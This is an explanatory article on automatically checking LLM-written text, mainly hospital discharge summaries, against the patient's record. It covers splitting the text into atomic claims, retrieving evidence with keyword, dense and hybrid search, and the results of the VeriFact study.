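# Checking LLM-written text against a source record by retrieving evidence

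## What does it mean to check a text against a record?

Checking a text against a record means deciding, for each statement in the text, whether a fixed collection of documents supports it. An editor does this when comparing an article with the reporter's interview notes. Researchers have built programs that do this automatically, and these programs now mostly check text that another program wrote.

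That other program is usually a large language model, which is trained on an enormous amount of writing and generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Its text is fluent whether or not the content is right. Researchers call a plausible statement with no basis a hallucination.

The best-studied case is in hospitals. When a patient goes home, a doctor writes a discharge summary, which includes a short narrative of the stay called the Brief Hospital Course. A language model can draft that narrative from the notes that nurses, physicians and radiologists wrote during the stay. Someone then has to check whether the draft agrees with the notes.

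### Why nobody reads the whole record

Medical records are often too long for doctors to check every draft against them. Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, counted the notes available to emergency physicians at a large American health system each time a patient arrived. In 2006, the first year of the system's electronic record, the median patient had 5 notes and 1,735 words. By 2022 the median was 359 notes and 58,662 words, and nearly one chart in five was longer than *Moby Dick*. An emergency physician who takes on three new patients an hour has about twenty minutes for each, including examination and treatment.

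Checking each statement in a summary takes longer than skimming a chart. In *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), 25 clinicians labelled 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 hospital stays, with three clinicians labelling each statement. This took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label. At that pace, one clinician would need more than an hour to check a typical model-written summary, even though the patients' records were short, with a median of 25 notes of about 375 words each. Rating a summary on nine general qualities is quicker. According to *Artificial Authority*, a review of language models as evaluators in healthcare, it took physicians about ten minutes and a model 22 seconds. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes expert review as the gold standard for finding errors in such summaries, but too slow and expensive for routine use.

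Language models can also take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, called the context window, is measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words (1,000 tokens make roughly 750 English words). The median chart that Patterson and colleagues measured in 2022 came to 98,308 tokens. That would have fitted into the 128,000-token window of GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model of the time, but a quarter of the charts ran to about 280,000 tokens or more. Although newer models accept more text, the usual design still picks out a small part of the record for each statement.

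### The parts of a verifier

A *verifier* is the whole program that checks a *candidate text* against its *source record*, the stored set of documents behind the text. Each document in the record is a *note*. The verifier starts by splitting the candidate text into *propositions*, the units that it checks separately. A proposition can be an ordinary sentence or an *atomic claim*, a short sentence that asserts a single thing about a single subject. The verifier splits the notes in the same way. A statement from the record is called a *fact* because the verifier treats it as true.

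The verifier then searches the stored facts for those relevant to each proposition. Much of this searching relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of passages. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a program can match "short of breath" with "struggling to breathe" despite their different wording. Recall and precision measure how well a search works. Recall is the share of all relevant items that the search finds, and precision is the share of found items that are relevant. If a record holds eight facts about a patient's breathing tube and a search returns ten facts, four of them about the tube, recall is 50% and precision is 40%.

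The retrieved facts, ordered and labelled with their origin, make up the *reference context*. The *judge*, normally a language model, receives one proposition with its reference context and returns a *verdict*. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), the public release of the study's data, defines three verdicts. A proposition is *Supported* if the record supports it in full, *Not Supported* if the record contradicts it or supports it only in part, and *Not Addressed* if the record does not mention the matter at all. Separating the last two is useful because a clinician would respond to them differently. A contradicted statement probably needs correcting, whereas an unmentioned one may be a hallucination or new information that the clinician wants to add to the record.

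### One patient, thirty propositions

The patient in Chung and colleagues' worked example was a 77-year-old man with acute cholangitis, an infection of the bile ducts. His notes come from MIMIC-III, a public collection of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with freely downloadable weights, summarised them in six sentences. The man arrived with nausea, vomiting and abdominal pain and went into septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. Doctors gave him vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, and a breathing tube. They then performed an ERCP, passing a flexible camera through the mouth to the bile duct. They found pus, sludge and stones and put in a stent to drain the duct. He improved and left intensive care, with a repeat ERCP planned in four weeks.

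Given different instructions, the same model split the six sentences into 30 atomic claims. The first sentence produced nine, including one for each symptom and each earlier illness. The third sentence, "Due to worsening septic shock, the patient required vasopressors and was intubated," became two claims, one about the vasopressors and one about the intubation, each giving septic shock as the cause.

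The claim about the tube was "The patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock." The verifier searched the facts from the man's record and assembled about two dozen of them into a reference context, in chronological order and labelled by type of note. Several of these facts came from nursing progress notes dated 4 days and 15 hours before discharge. The nurses wrote that the patient "was intubated for the procedure", returned to intensive care with the tube in place, and had it removed shortly afterwards. The judge returned Not Supported, on the ground that the tube was for procedures.

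The man did have a breathing tube, and he was in septic shock. The error is in the words "due to". The claim about vasopressors, from the same sentence, passed. If the verifier had checked the whole sentence at once, it would have had to give a single label to a correct statement and an incorrect one. A doctor might still object that shock can be part of the reason for intubating someone before a procedure, so both explanations could be true. The verdict does not settle that. The judge is instructed to treat the reference context as correct and compare the proposition with it, and the nurses had recorded a different reason.

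In the whole summary, the judge found 27 propositions Supported (90%), 2 Not Supported and 1 Not Addressed. The other Not Supported claim was that the man had a history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. The Not Addressed claim was that he had presented with vomiting. The judge gave nearly the same reason for both verdicts, which was that the reference context does not mention the claim. The context did contain a lot about other heart trouble, which may have led the judge to label the cardiomyopathy claim Not Supported, but by the definitions above, Not Addressed looks like the better label for it. The two negative verdicts are therefore hard to tell apart even in an example chosen for illustration, though on model-written summaries the system's verdicts matched the clinicians' consensus up to 92.7% of the time.

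### Where the method comes from

Most parts of this kind of checking were developed before hospitals used it. For *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), annotators wrote 185,445 claims by extracting and altering sentences from Wikipedia. In a separate step, annotators labelled each claim Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo and marked the sentences that justified the label. The accompanying program found likely pages, selected sentences from them and compared those sentences with the claim. It labelled 50.91% of claims correctly, compared with about 33% for guessing, but only 31.87% when it also had to provide the right evidence. Selecting the sentences was the hardest part. The FEVER claims were short, and people had written them to stand alone. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes a test for the output of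 language models. A statement s is attributable to a source P if an ordinary listener would agree that "According to P, s". The meaning of s has to be clear first, so nobody can apply the test to "He was 25 years old" without knowing who he is and which moment the sentence refers to.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) added smaller units and a percentage score in *FActScore*. They found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's short biographies mixed supported and unsupported information, so they broke each biography into atomic claims, which they call "atomic facts", and divided the number that Wikipedia supports by the total. ChatGPT scored 58%. By the same formula, the cholangitis summary scores 27/30. Human checking cost $4 per biography, so they automated it with retrieval and a language model as judge. In January 2025, Chung and colleagues applied the procedure to patient records, using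 the patient's own notes in place of Wikipedia, and *NEJM AI* published the study that December. *CuraView* (2026) applies a detector of this kind to model-written discharge summaries, and *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) adds a step in which the program rewrites the claims that fail.

### Support and truth

All of these methods measure support, which is a relation between a statement and some documents. Documents can support a false statement or fail to support a true one, because truth depends on the world rather than on the documents.

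A true statement can lack support in the source record. The man with cholangitis, for example, may well have vomited before he reached the hospital. Chung and colleagues tested both model-written summaries and ones that the patients' own doctors had written years earlier. Those doctors had talked with the patients and could read notes from other wards and clinics, whereas MIMIC-III contains mainly intensive-care notes and reports from radiology and cardiology. Much of what the doctors correctly wrote is therefore missing from the record, and a verifier should mark it Not Addressed.

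A false statement can also have support. If a physician entered a wrong diagnosis and the summary repeats it, the verdict will be Supported, because the verifier checks the summary only against the notes. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoided absolute judgments about factuality and left the quality of the source to other measures. This limits what a verdict establishes, but anyone with the same documents can check it by repeating the comparison.

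The percentage also depends on three assumptions that Min and colleagues list: whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, every claim counts equally, and the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these come reasonably close to meeting the assumptions. Even there, they found a film producer credited with one award for a film in a table and "various" awards for the same film in the running text. A hospital record meets the assumptions less well because many people contribute to it at different points in an illness. Equal weighting is also a problem in medicine because the wrong reason for a breathing tube lowers the score by as much as a wrong age.

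The score also doesn't measure what a text leaves out. In search terms, it measures the text's precision but not its recall. Min and colleagues describe a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate line by line but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. A discharge summary that omitted a dangerous drug allergy could likewise score 100%, and Chung and colleagues acknowledge that VeriFact does not detect omissions.

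Checking against a closed record also differs from fact-checking on the open web. In *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, a hypothetical patient asks a language model whether a medical statement is true, and the model has to choose a verdict from "false" to "true", or "uncertain", and cite the websites it relied on. If one search turns up nothing useful, the model can try another source, and it has to decide which sources to trust. With a patient's record, that decision is made before the checking starts, and there is nowhere else to look, so a thorough search that finds nothing is itself a result. But the judge sees only the reference context, not the whole record, so Not Addressed can mean either that no note mentions the matter or that the search missed a note that does.

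## How is a text split into statements that can be checked?

A paragraph usually makes many statements, and the record may support some and contradict others. A single verdict on the whole cholangitis summary would have to be Not Supported, and the doctor would have to find its three faulty claims without help. A verifier avoids this by splitting the text into smaller statements, and how it splits the text affects which errors it can find.

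### Sentences or atomic claims

Splitting a text into sentences takes less work than splitting it into atomic claims. A simple program can find where sentences end, and the split keeps the author's wording and leaves words such as "because" and "if" next to the things they connect. But one sentence can contain several claims that deserve different verdicts. The first sentence of the cholangitis summary contains nine claims, two of which failed. Chung and colleagues found that clinicians agreed less often when judging sentences than when judging atomic claims.

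Atomic claims show where the error is, but there are more of them to check. The summaries in Chung and colleagues' dataset produced 4,182 sentences and 9,108 atomic claims, and each one needs its own search and call to the judge. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *VeriFastScore* that programs that check claims one by one can take more than 100 seconds for a single response. They trained a small model to extract and check all the claims in one pass, with about 4,000 tokens of evidence as input.

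Sentences did worse than atomic claims in some respects, but on model-written summaries VeriFact's verdicts matched the clinicians' slightly more often for sentences, perhaps because fifty retrieved sentences contain more information than fifty atomic claims.

### How VeriFact does it

VeriFact first cuts the text into chunks of at most 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) and tries to cut where the meaning shifts. It slides a three-sentence window along the text and computes an embedding, a list of numbers representing the window's meaning, at each position. It measures the cosine distance between neighbouring embeddings, which is 0 when they point in the same direction and grows as their directions diverge. It cuts where this distance is in the top 10% for that text, then repeats the process on any chunk that is still too long.

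VeriFact gets sentences by running an ordinary sentence splitter on each chunk. It gets atomic claims by giving the chunk to Llama 3.1 70B with two successive prompts. With the first, the model checks whether the chunk contains any claim, which screens out fragments such as "I ate a". With the second, it lists all the claims. Each claim should make one assertion, with a subject, a predicate and an object, and should be clear on its own. The list should cover everything in the chunk and keep the context in which each claim appeared.

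The model also has to extract claims as the text states them, even if they are false. The prompt's example is a sentence saying that Einstein won the Nobel prize in 1968 for discovering the photoelectric effect, which the sample answer splits into one claim about the reason and one about the year. The year is wrong, since Einstein died in 1955, but the model should keep it. If the model corrected the year, the claim would pass the check and the mistake would stay in the text.

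VeriFact always uses the same unit for the summary and the notes, so it compares sentences with sentences and atomic claims with atomic claims. A splitting error in the summary makes one verdict unreliable, but an error in splitting a note creates a false fact that can appear in the reference context of many propositions. For example, the prompt allows a claim to be a hypothesis, such as possible pneumonia. If the fact extracted from a note drops the word "possible", the judge will treat the pneumonia as established.

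### Statements that cannot be true or false

Only statements that can be true or false can be checked, and a lot of clinical text can't be either. Chung and colleagues call a proposition invalid if it is an instruction, a question, an incomplete statement or too vague to evaluate. One of their vague examples is "Found to be supratherapeutic", which means that a drug level was too high but does not name the drug. A language model labelled the propositions, and a clinician then reviewed all the labels.

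By this standard, 19.8% of the sentences from doctor-written summaries were invalid, compared with 0.4% of the atomic claims from the same summaries. Most of the invalid sentences were incomplete or vague. Doctors often write in lists and fragments, which a sentence splitter handles badly. Few sentences or claims from model-written summaries were invalid, because language models tend to write full sentences. The standard was fairly lenient. Bad grammar did not count against a proposition, a missing subject could be assumed to be the patient, and a sentence with several claims passed if at least one was valid.

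The 0.4% means that the extractor nearly always writes well-formed statements, but it doesn't measure whether the summary made those statements. If a doctor wrote "consider stopping warfarin" and the extractor turned this into a claim that the patient stopped warfarin, the claim would still count as valid.

### Errors that splitting creates or hides

One model-written summary listed a chest X-ray, an ECG, CT scans and a transthoracic echocardiogram, which together "showed no evidence of acute cardiopulmonary process, endocarditis, or orbital cellulitis". Four tests and three conditions allow twelve pairings, and the sentence doesn't specify which are meant, though a doctor could easily match them. The extractor produced the claim "The transthoracic echocardiogram showed no evidence of orbital cellulitis", which pairs an ultrasound of the heart with an infection around the eyes. No note is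 likely to discuss that pairing, so the summary could score lower because of how the extractor split the sentence.

Splitting can also hide an error. The judge could catch the wrong reason for the breathing tube only because VeriFact's extractor had kept the words "due to worsening septic shock" in the claim. A splitter designed to produce the smallest possible units might turn that sentence of the summary into three claims: the septic shock was worsening, the patient required vasopressors, and the patient was intubated. All three would probably pass, raising the summary's score from 27 out of 30 to 29 out of 31 even though the wrong explanation would still be in the text.

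Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how often this kind of loss happens in general text. Their system, presented at the language-processing conference EMNLP, is also called VeriFact, but it comes from a different group and checks chatbot answers against Google Search. Four annotators examined 451 claims that an earlier program, SAFE, had extracted from such answers. They found that 12.68% were incomplete, and about half of those had lost a condition. For example, SAFE extracted the claim that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more, but left out the condition that demand for gold jewellery disappears. On average, each answer also lost 1.24 causal or temporal links.

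The annotators then repaired the incomplete claims in a second set of answers, which the researchers had chosen because it contained many such claims. The verdict changed for 24.9% of the repaired claims. Supported verdicts became much less common and contradicted ones more common, so the incomplete claims had made the answers look more accurate than they were.

Liu and colleagues' system uses three language models to check for incomplete claims and lost links, and rewrites the claims if any of the three flags a problem. On the difficult answers, 22.5% of its claims were incomplete, compared with 56.7% for SAFE. GPT-4o counted the incomplete claims and was also one of the three models that flagged problems, which could favour the system. When GPT-4o was left out of the flagging, the share of incomplete claims was still only 26.3%.

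### Making a claim stand alone

*Decontextualisation* means rewriting a statement so that a reader can understand it without the surrounding text. In a biography this mostly means replacing "he" with a name. In a patient's record the subject is nearly always the patient, and it is harder to keep track of times, places and procedures. Two of the claims from the cholangitis summary were "The patient's condition improved post-procedure" and "A stent was placed for drainage." The surrounding text makes it fairly clear that the procedure was the ERCP and that the stent went into the bile duct, but neither claim includes this. A man with coronary artery disease might also have notes about a stent in a heart artery, and only the words "for drainage" would help a search find the right one.

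VeriFact's extractor receives only one chunk at a time, so it cannot use explanations from earlier chunks. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026), the model receives the two sentences before and after the one it is splitting. It first picks out the verifiable part of the sentence and rewrites it to stand alone. It then lists the relations that matter to the meaning, such as cause, time and negation, before writing the claims.

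Medical advice is especially hard to split because so much of it is conditional. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to patients' questions. One answer was that doctors may recommend a specialist if certain tests are rare. The splitting method that Min and colleagues designed for biographies extracted "The tests are rare", which the answer never asserted. It also extracted the recommendation without its condition.

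Two annotators reviewed the claims that each splitter extracted from three answers. They accepted 14 of 75 from Min and colleagues' method, 28 of 39 from a prompt written for medical answers, and 9 of 10 from VeriScore, a splitter trained to extract only verifiable claims. These rates are rough because the sample is very small. In the full set of 300 answers, VeriScore extracted no claims from 44. The choice of splitter also had a large effect on the scores for the full set. Against the same medical texts, the answers averaged 45% with Min and colleagues' method, 63% with the medical prompt and 65% with VeriScore, so percentages from different splitters are not comparable.

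### How far models differ on patient notes

In *FactEHR*, Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024) had four language models split 2,168 notes from three hospital systems into facts. They tested the results using entailment, where one text entails another if anyone who accepts the first has to accept the second. To measure precision, they checked whether the note entails each extracted fact. To measure recall, they checked whether the list of facts entails each sentence of the note. GPT-4o judged the resulting 987,266 pairs of texts. On the 1,036 pairs that clinicians also labelled, GPT-4o found 96% of the entailments that the clinicians found, and 86% of the ones it reported were correct.

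The models differed a great deal in how many facts they extracted per sentence:

| Model | Procedure notes | Nursing notes | Progress notes | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.45 | 2.37 | 1.28 | 1.30 |
| o1-mini | 1.45 | 2.42 | 1.46 | 1.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.12 | 2.05 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.89 | 1.58 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

On discharge summaries, o1-mini extracted 2.6 times as many facts as Llama 3 8B, which produced facts for only about a fifth of the sentences. The better models made few false statements but left facts out. GPT-4o's precision on discharge summaries was 97.0% and its recall was 79.0%. Ignoring stray numbers and other fragments, and giving dense sentences more weight, raises its recall to 86.9%. Clinicians reviewed twenty of the decompositions in full and judged only one complete. All four models date from 2024, and current ones probably miss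 less.

If the splitter misses a claim in the summary, the verifier never checks it. The splitter can also miss a fact in the notes, and the verifier can then mark a correct summary statement as Not Addressed, however good the search is.

### When splitting helps

Results conflict on whether splitting makes verdicts more accurate. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, suspected that the effect depends on the evidence given with each part. They split 399 complicated rumours from Twitter into 1,169 sub-claims, and annotators marked the passages in news articles that bear on each sub-claim. The language model Qwen3-14B then judged whether each whole rumour was true. The researchers scored its verdicts with macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each label, weights the labels equally and runs from 0 to 1.

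The model scored 0.564 without splitting and 0.627 when it received the sub-claims, their correct labels and the matching passages for each. When the researchers instead repeated all the evidence after every sub-claim, it scored 0.587, and the difference from not splitting could have been due to chance. On MMM-Fact, a general fact-checking collection without matched passages or labels for the sub-claims, splitting lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688.

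The improvement to 0.627 depended on giving the model correct true-or-false labels for the sub-claims, which a real verifier wouldn't have in advance. With matched evidence and no labels, the model scored 0.549, slightly below its result without splitting. When Qwen3-14B predicted the labels itself, it scored 0.596 with matched evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence. Matching evidence to each sub-claim therefore seems to matter a lot, but it doesn't guarantee a benefit. VeriFact also retrieves facts for each proposition separately, though it uses a search program for the matching, which Akhter and colleagues' annotators did by hand.

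Akhter and colleagues also argue that a wrong label on a sub-claim does more damage than an abstention. They tried a second labeller that was clearly worse than Qwen3-14B on the sub-claims but answered "unverified" about twice as often. With matched evidence, it led to almost the same score on whole rumours (0.584). This fits their argument but only weakly supports it, because the scores varied so much between runs.

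Methods also differ in how finely they split a text. Magomere and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to split sentences, rewarding it when its claims led the judge to the right verdict and when they met a checklist of quality criteria. Across six test settings, it averaged 8 claims per text and a macro F1 of 71.75%. Min and colleagues' method averaged 23 claims and scored 65.51%. Many of its claims overlapped or were trivial, such as the claim that 12 February 2025 is a date. DyDecomp, a system that seldom splits text, averaged fewer than 2 claims and scored 65.91%. On long answers from Microsoft's Copilot, DyDecomp caught only 8% of the unsupported answers, compared with 50% for the trained model.

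Training improved the small model by 2.58 points over the same model with only a prompt, matching a prompted model fifty times its size (71.07%). But the reward had to include the checklist. When Magomere and colleagues rewarded only agreement with the correct verdict, the model learned to split less, and its results on an unfamiliar dataset fell below the untrained model's.

### Combining the verdicts

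Chung and colleagues report the percentage of propositions with each verdict, so they don't have to combine the verdicts. A program that has to accept or reject a whole sentence needs a rule for combining the verdicts on that sentence's claims. Magomere and colleagues use the AND rule, under which a sentence is Supported only if all its claims are Supported.

Under this rule, the more claims a correct sentence contains, the more likely the verifier is to reject it. Suppose the record supports all n claims in a sentence, and the judge is right about each with probability p, independently of the others. The sentence then passes with probability pⁿ. If the judge is right 95% of the time, a sentence with nine claims passes with probability 0.95⁹, or about 0.63, so the verifier would wrongly reject more than a third of such sentences. With thirty claims, the probability of passing drops to about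 0.21. To pass correct nine-claim sentences 95% of the time, the judge would have to judge about 99.4% of individual claims correctly.

The rule rarely passes a sentence that contains an unsupported claim. If one of the nine claims is unsupported, the sentence passes only when the judge misses that claim and gets the other eight right, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.95⁸, or about 0.03. In practice the judge's errors are not independent, because it reads overlapping evidence for neighbouring claims. If its errors cluster in the same sentences, it will wrongly reject fewer correct sentences than the formula predicts.

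The AND rule also assumes that the claims together mean the same as the sentence. If the splitter drops a link such as "due to", a wrong sentence can pass. If it splits "the fever came from pneumonia or an infected catheter" into one claim for each cause, a correct sentence can fail because the rule requires support for both.

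## How are the relevant facts found in the record?

A patient's notes contain far more facts than the judge receives for any one proposition. In Chung and colleagues' study, the doctors' summaries had about 49 atomic claims in 334 words. If a typical patient's 25 notes yield claims at the same rate, the record would hold roughly 1,400 facts. VeriFact passes at most 50 of them to the judge. If the search misses the one fact that settles a proposition, the judge cannot recover it.

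### Indexing the facts

The verifier does most of the search work before there is anything to check, by building an index of the facts once and using it for every proposition. For keyword retrieval, the index lists each word with the facts that contain it, like the index at the back of a book. For dense retrieval, a model computes an embedding, or vector, for each fact, and a database stores them.

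Chung and colleagues used a general-purpose embedding model, BGE-M3, and the Qdrant database. Comparing a query with every stored vector would be slow in a very large collection, so Qdrant links each vector to some of its near neighbours. A search follows these links towards vectors that are closer to the query and stops when it can't get closer. This is fast but occasionally misses a good match. They also stored each fact with details of its note, such as the type, the time and the hospital stay, so a search can cover either the whole record or only the current admission.

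### Keyword retrieval

One claim in the cholangitis summary was "The patient had a history of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease." A physician had written that the patient "has a history of COPD". A keyword search would match "patient" and "history" but not the disease, because its abbreviation and full name share no words. Keyword search works better for exact terms, such as the name of an unusual drug.

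The standard way to score shared words is a formula called BM25. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, give it in this form:

BM25(d, q) = Σ IDF(t) × f(k₁ + 1) / [f + k₁(1 − b + b × L/A)]

Here q is the query (the proposition), d is a stored fact, and the sum runs over the words t in the query. The word t appears f times in the fact, which has length L, and the average length of all facts is A. The constants k₁ and b are usually about 1.5 and 0.75.

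IDF stands for inverse document frequency, which gives rare words more weight. A common version is ln(1 + (n − m + 0.5)/(m + 0.5)), where n is the number of facts and m is the number that contain the word. If 1,200 of 1,400 facts contain "patient" and 8 contain "intubated", the weights are about 0.15 and 5.1, so a match on "intubated" counts more than thirty times as much.

The rest of the formula adjusts for repetition and length. In a fact of average length, the multiplier on a word's weight is 1 if the word appears once and 1.43 if it appears twice, and it stays below 2.5 however often the word appears. In a fact twice the average length, the multiplier for one appearance is only 0.69. These adjustments matter for web pages and long articles, but atomic facts are all short and seldom repeat a word, so their scores depend mostly on IDF.

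VeriFact uses a learned alternative to BM25. The M3 model weights each token in the proposition and in the fact by importance. For each token that appears in both texts, the search multiplies the two weights, then adds up the products.

### Dense retrieval

Dense retrieval compares vectors, so it can match "COPD" with the full name of the disease. VeriFact scores each fact by the dot product of its vector with the proposition's vector. To calculate this, the program multiplies the first number in one vector by the first number in the other, does the same for each later pair, and adds up the products:

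q · d = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

Real vectors contain many more numbers, but two are enough to show how the scoring works. If the proposition's vector is (0.6, 0.8), a fact with vector (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and a fact with vector (0.8, −0.6) scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. These vectors have length 1, so their dot product equals their cosine similarity. VeriFact cuts text into chunks using cosine distance, which is 1 minus cosine similarity.

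The embedding model computes each fact's vector without access to the later query. This one list of numbers has to represent the whole fact, so small but important details can have little effect on the score. For the claim about COPD, VeriFact's reference context also included "The patient complained of shortness of breath," which is a symptom of COPD but also of many other illnesses.

### Hybrid search

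Hybrid search runs a keyword search and a dense search and combines their scores. The scores can't simply be added because they are on different scales. A dot product might be 0.7 where a keyword score is 9. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) first rescales both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1, then takes a weighted average, R = αS + (1 − α)B, where S is the rescaled dense score, B is the rescaled keyword (BM25) score, and α is the weight on the dense score.

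The table below applies this to the claim "The patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock." The first fact comes from the man's record, but the other facts and all the scores are fictional.

| Fact | Dense | Keyword | S | B | R (α = 0.5) | R (α = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient was intubated for the procedure. | 0.78 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| The patient has septic shock. | 0.74 | 9 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
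| A breathing tube was placed before the ERCP. | 0.70 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| The patient received vasopressors. | 0.58 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The lowest dense score is 0.58 and the highest is 0.78, so the second fact's rescaled score is (0.74 − 0.58)/(0.78 − 0.58) = 0.80. With equal weights, the fact about septic shock ranks first, although it doesn't explain why the man had a tube. When the dense score gets 90% of the weight, the fact that explains the tube ranks first. The fact about a breathing tube shares almost no words with the claim, and only the dense search ranks it above the fact about vasopressors.

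Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues tried eleven values of α on 166 scientific claims, each paired with the abstract of a research paper. They counted the claims for which the top five sentences included at least one that human annotators had marked as evidence. The count was 154 with BM25 alone, 155 with dense search alone, and 158 with an equal mixture. The best ranking overall came from α = 0.9. These gains are small, and picking five sentences from one abstract is much easier than picking them from a hospital record.

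VeriFact uses a related method called distribution-based score fusion. This method usually sets the ends of the scale from the average and spread of each list's scores, rather than from the lowest and highest, so that one extreme score doesn't squeeze the others into a narrow range.

### Reranking

A reranker is a model that processes the proposition and one fact together and scores how relevant the fact is. This lets it respond to details that comparing separate vectors can miss, such as whether a fact about a breathing tube gives a reason for the tube. But the reranker has to run once for every pair. Scoring 1,400 facts against each of thirty propositions would take 42,000 runs, so verifiers first produce a shortlist with a search that takes less computation.

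In VeriFact, the length of the shortlist depends on N, the number of facts in the reference context. The dense and keyword searches each return N facts, so the merged list has at most 2N. The program removes exact duplicates, the reranker rescores the rest, and the top N go to the judge. The reranker only scores facts that the searches returned, so a fact that both searches missed can't reach the judge. With N = 50, it scores at most 100 facts per proposition.

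### VeriFact's retrieval experiment

Chung and colleagues compared dense, hybrid and reranked search, retrieving 5, 10, 25 or 50 facts from either the current admission or the whole record. They also tried three ways of presenting the facts, which made 72 combinations for each kind of text and proposition. The clinicians gave each proposition a verdict but did not mark the facts behind it, so the search's recall can't be calculated directly from their labels. The researchers measured how often the system's final verdict matched the clinicians' consensus.

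These are the results for atomic claims from model-written summaries, with the facts in chronological order and labelled with dates and times:

| Top N | Dense, whole record | Hybrid, whole record | Reranked, whole record | Reranked, current admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68.4% | 70.7% | 70.9% | 65.6% |
| 10 | 75.2% | 77.2% | 77.3% | 72.8% |
| 25 | 84.0% | 84.9% | 85.3% | 81.1% |
| 50 | 87.6% | 88.6% | 88.8% | 83.6% |

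The number of facts retrieved matters far more than the search method. With reranking, going from 5 facts to 50 adds 17.9 points. Replacing dense search with reranked search adds 2.5 points with 5 facts and 1.2 with 50. For sentences, the gain from reranking shrinks from 7.5 points to 0.5. This makes sense because a relevant fact ranked eighth misses a list of five unless a reranker moves it up, but it makes a list of fifty either way.

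Usmanova and colleagues found something similar when they searched 5,183 biomedical abstracts for evidence about scientific claims. A competition-winning system that searches with embeddings found 73% of the relevant abstracts in its top five results, compared with 22% for TF-IDF, a simpler relative of BM25. In the top twenty, however, TF-IDF found more of them (81% against 75%).

Part of the advantage over dense search may come from how VeriFact handles duplicates. Clinicians often paste old text into new notes, so the same fact can appear many times. The dense method retrieves N facts and then deletes exact duplicates without replacing them, which can leave the judge with fewer than N. The hybrid and reranked methods start from a longer list, so they can replace the deleted duplicates. In the table, reranking adds at most 0.4 points to hybrid search. It helped more when the facts were in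 order of relevance, adding 2.9 points at N = 50.

Searching the whole record adds 5.2 points at N = 50. This is surprising because most of these patients had few notes from earlier stays, and the model wrote its summaries from the current admission alone, so the current notes should support any fact it copied correctly. Perhaps older notes state the patients' long-standing illnesses more plainly. The clinicians also had the whole record when they chose their labels, so a verifier that searches only part of it has less evidence than they did.

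### Do more facts keep helping?

Chung and colleagues stopped at 50 facts because of hardware limits. They write that performance had not leveled off and that retrieving more facts might improve it. This is plausible for atomic claims from model-written summaries, where agreement rose by 3.5 points between 25 and 50 facts. That gain is smaller than the earlier ones but too large to attribute to chance.

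Results differed in other parts of the experiment. With reranking, agreement on sentences from model-written summaries went from 91.6% to 92.1%, well within the margin of error. On sentences from doctor-written summaries, with only two labels (Supported and everything else), it went from 76.5% with 5 facts to 78.0% with 10 and 78.3% with 25, then fell to 76.7% with 50. Of the 18 combinations of method, presentation and scope for these sentences, 14 did worse with 50 facts than with 25, including all 12 that used hybrid or reranked search. The largest drop was 1.7 points, and all 18 used the same sentences, so this isn't strong evidence that the extra facts hurt performance, but it does suggest that performance had levelled off for this kind of text.

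One possible reason is that extra facts also produce false support, where the judge accepts a statement that the record doesn't back up. An added fact might be the right evidence, or it might only look close enough for the judge to accept it. Which effect is larger depends on how many of the propositions the record supports.

Suppose that doubling the number of facts corrects the verdict on 4% of the supported propositions and makes it wrong on 6% of the unsupported ones. If 90% of the propositions have support, agreement rises by 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 3.0 points. If only half have support, the same judge behavior lowers agreement by 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1.0 point. Most claims in the model-written summaries have support, whereas doctors included many things that are missing from the available notes. This could explain why doubling the number of facts affects agreement differently for the two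 kinds of summary.

It would also mean that the rising agreement numbers for model-written summaries are partly misleading. When the record supports nearly everything in a summary, a judge that answers Supported more often will agree with the clinicians more often, even if it catches fewer of the errors it is meant to find.

The agreement figures can't show how often this happens. Across all the text types, most verdicts stayed the same as N grew, and most of those that changed moved towards the clinicians' label, but some moved away from it. The drop could also have other causes. For example, fifty sentences could be more text than the judge can use well. Chung and colleagues released data in 2026 that include every retrieved reference context and the verdicts from 54 versions of the system, so other researchers should be able to count the false Supported verdicts directly.

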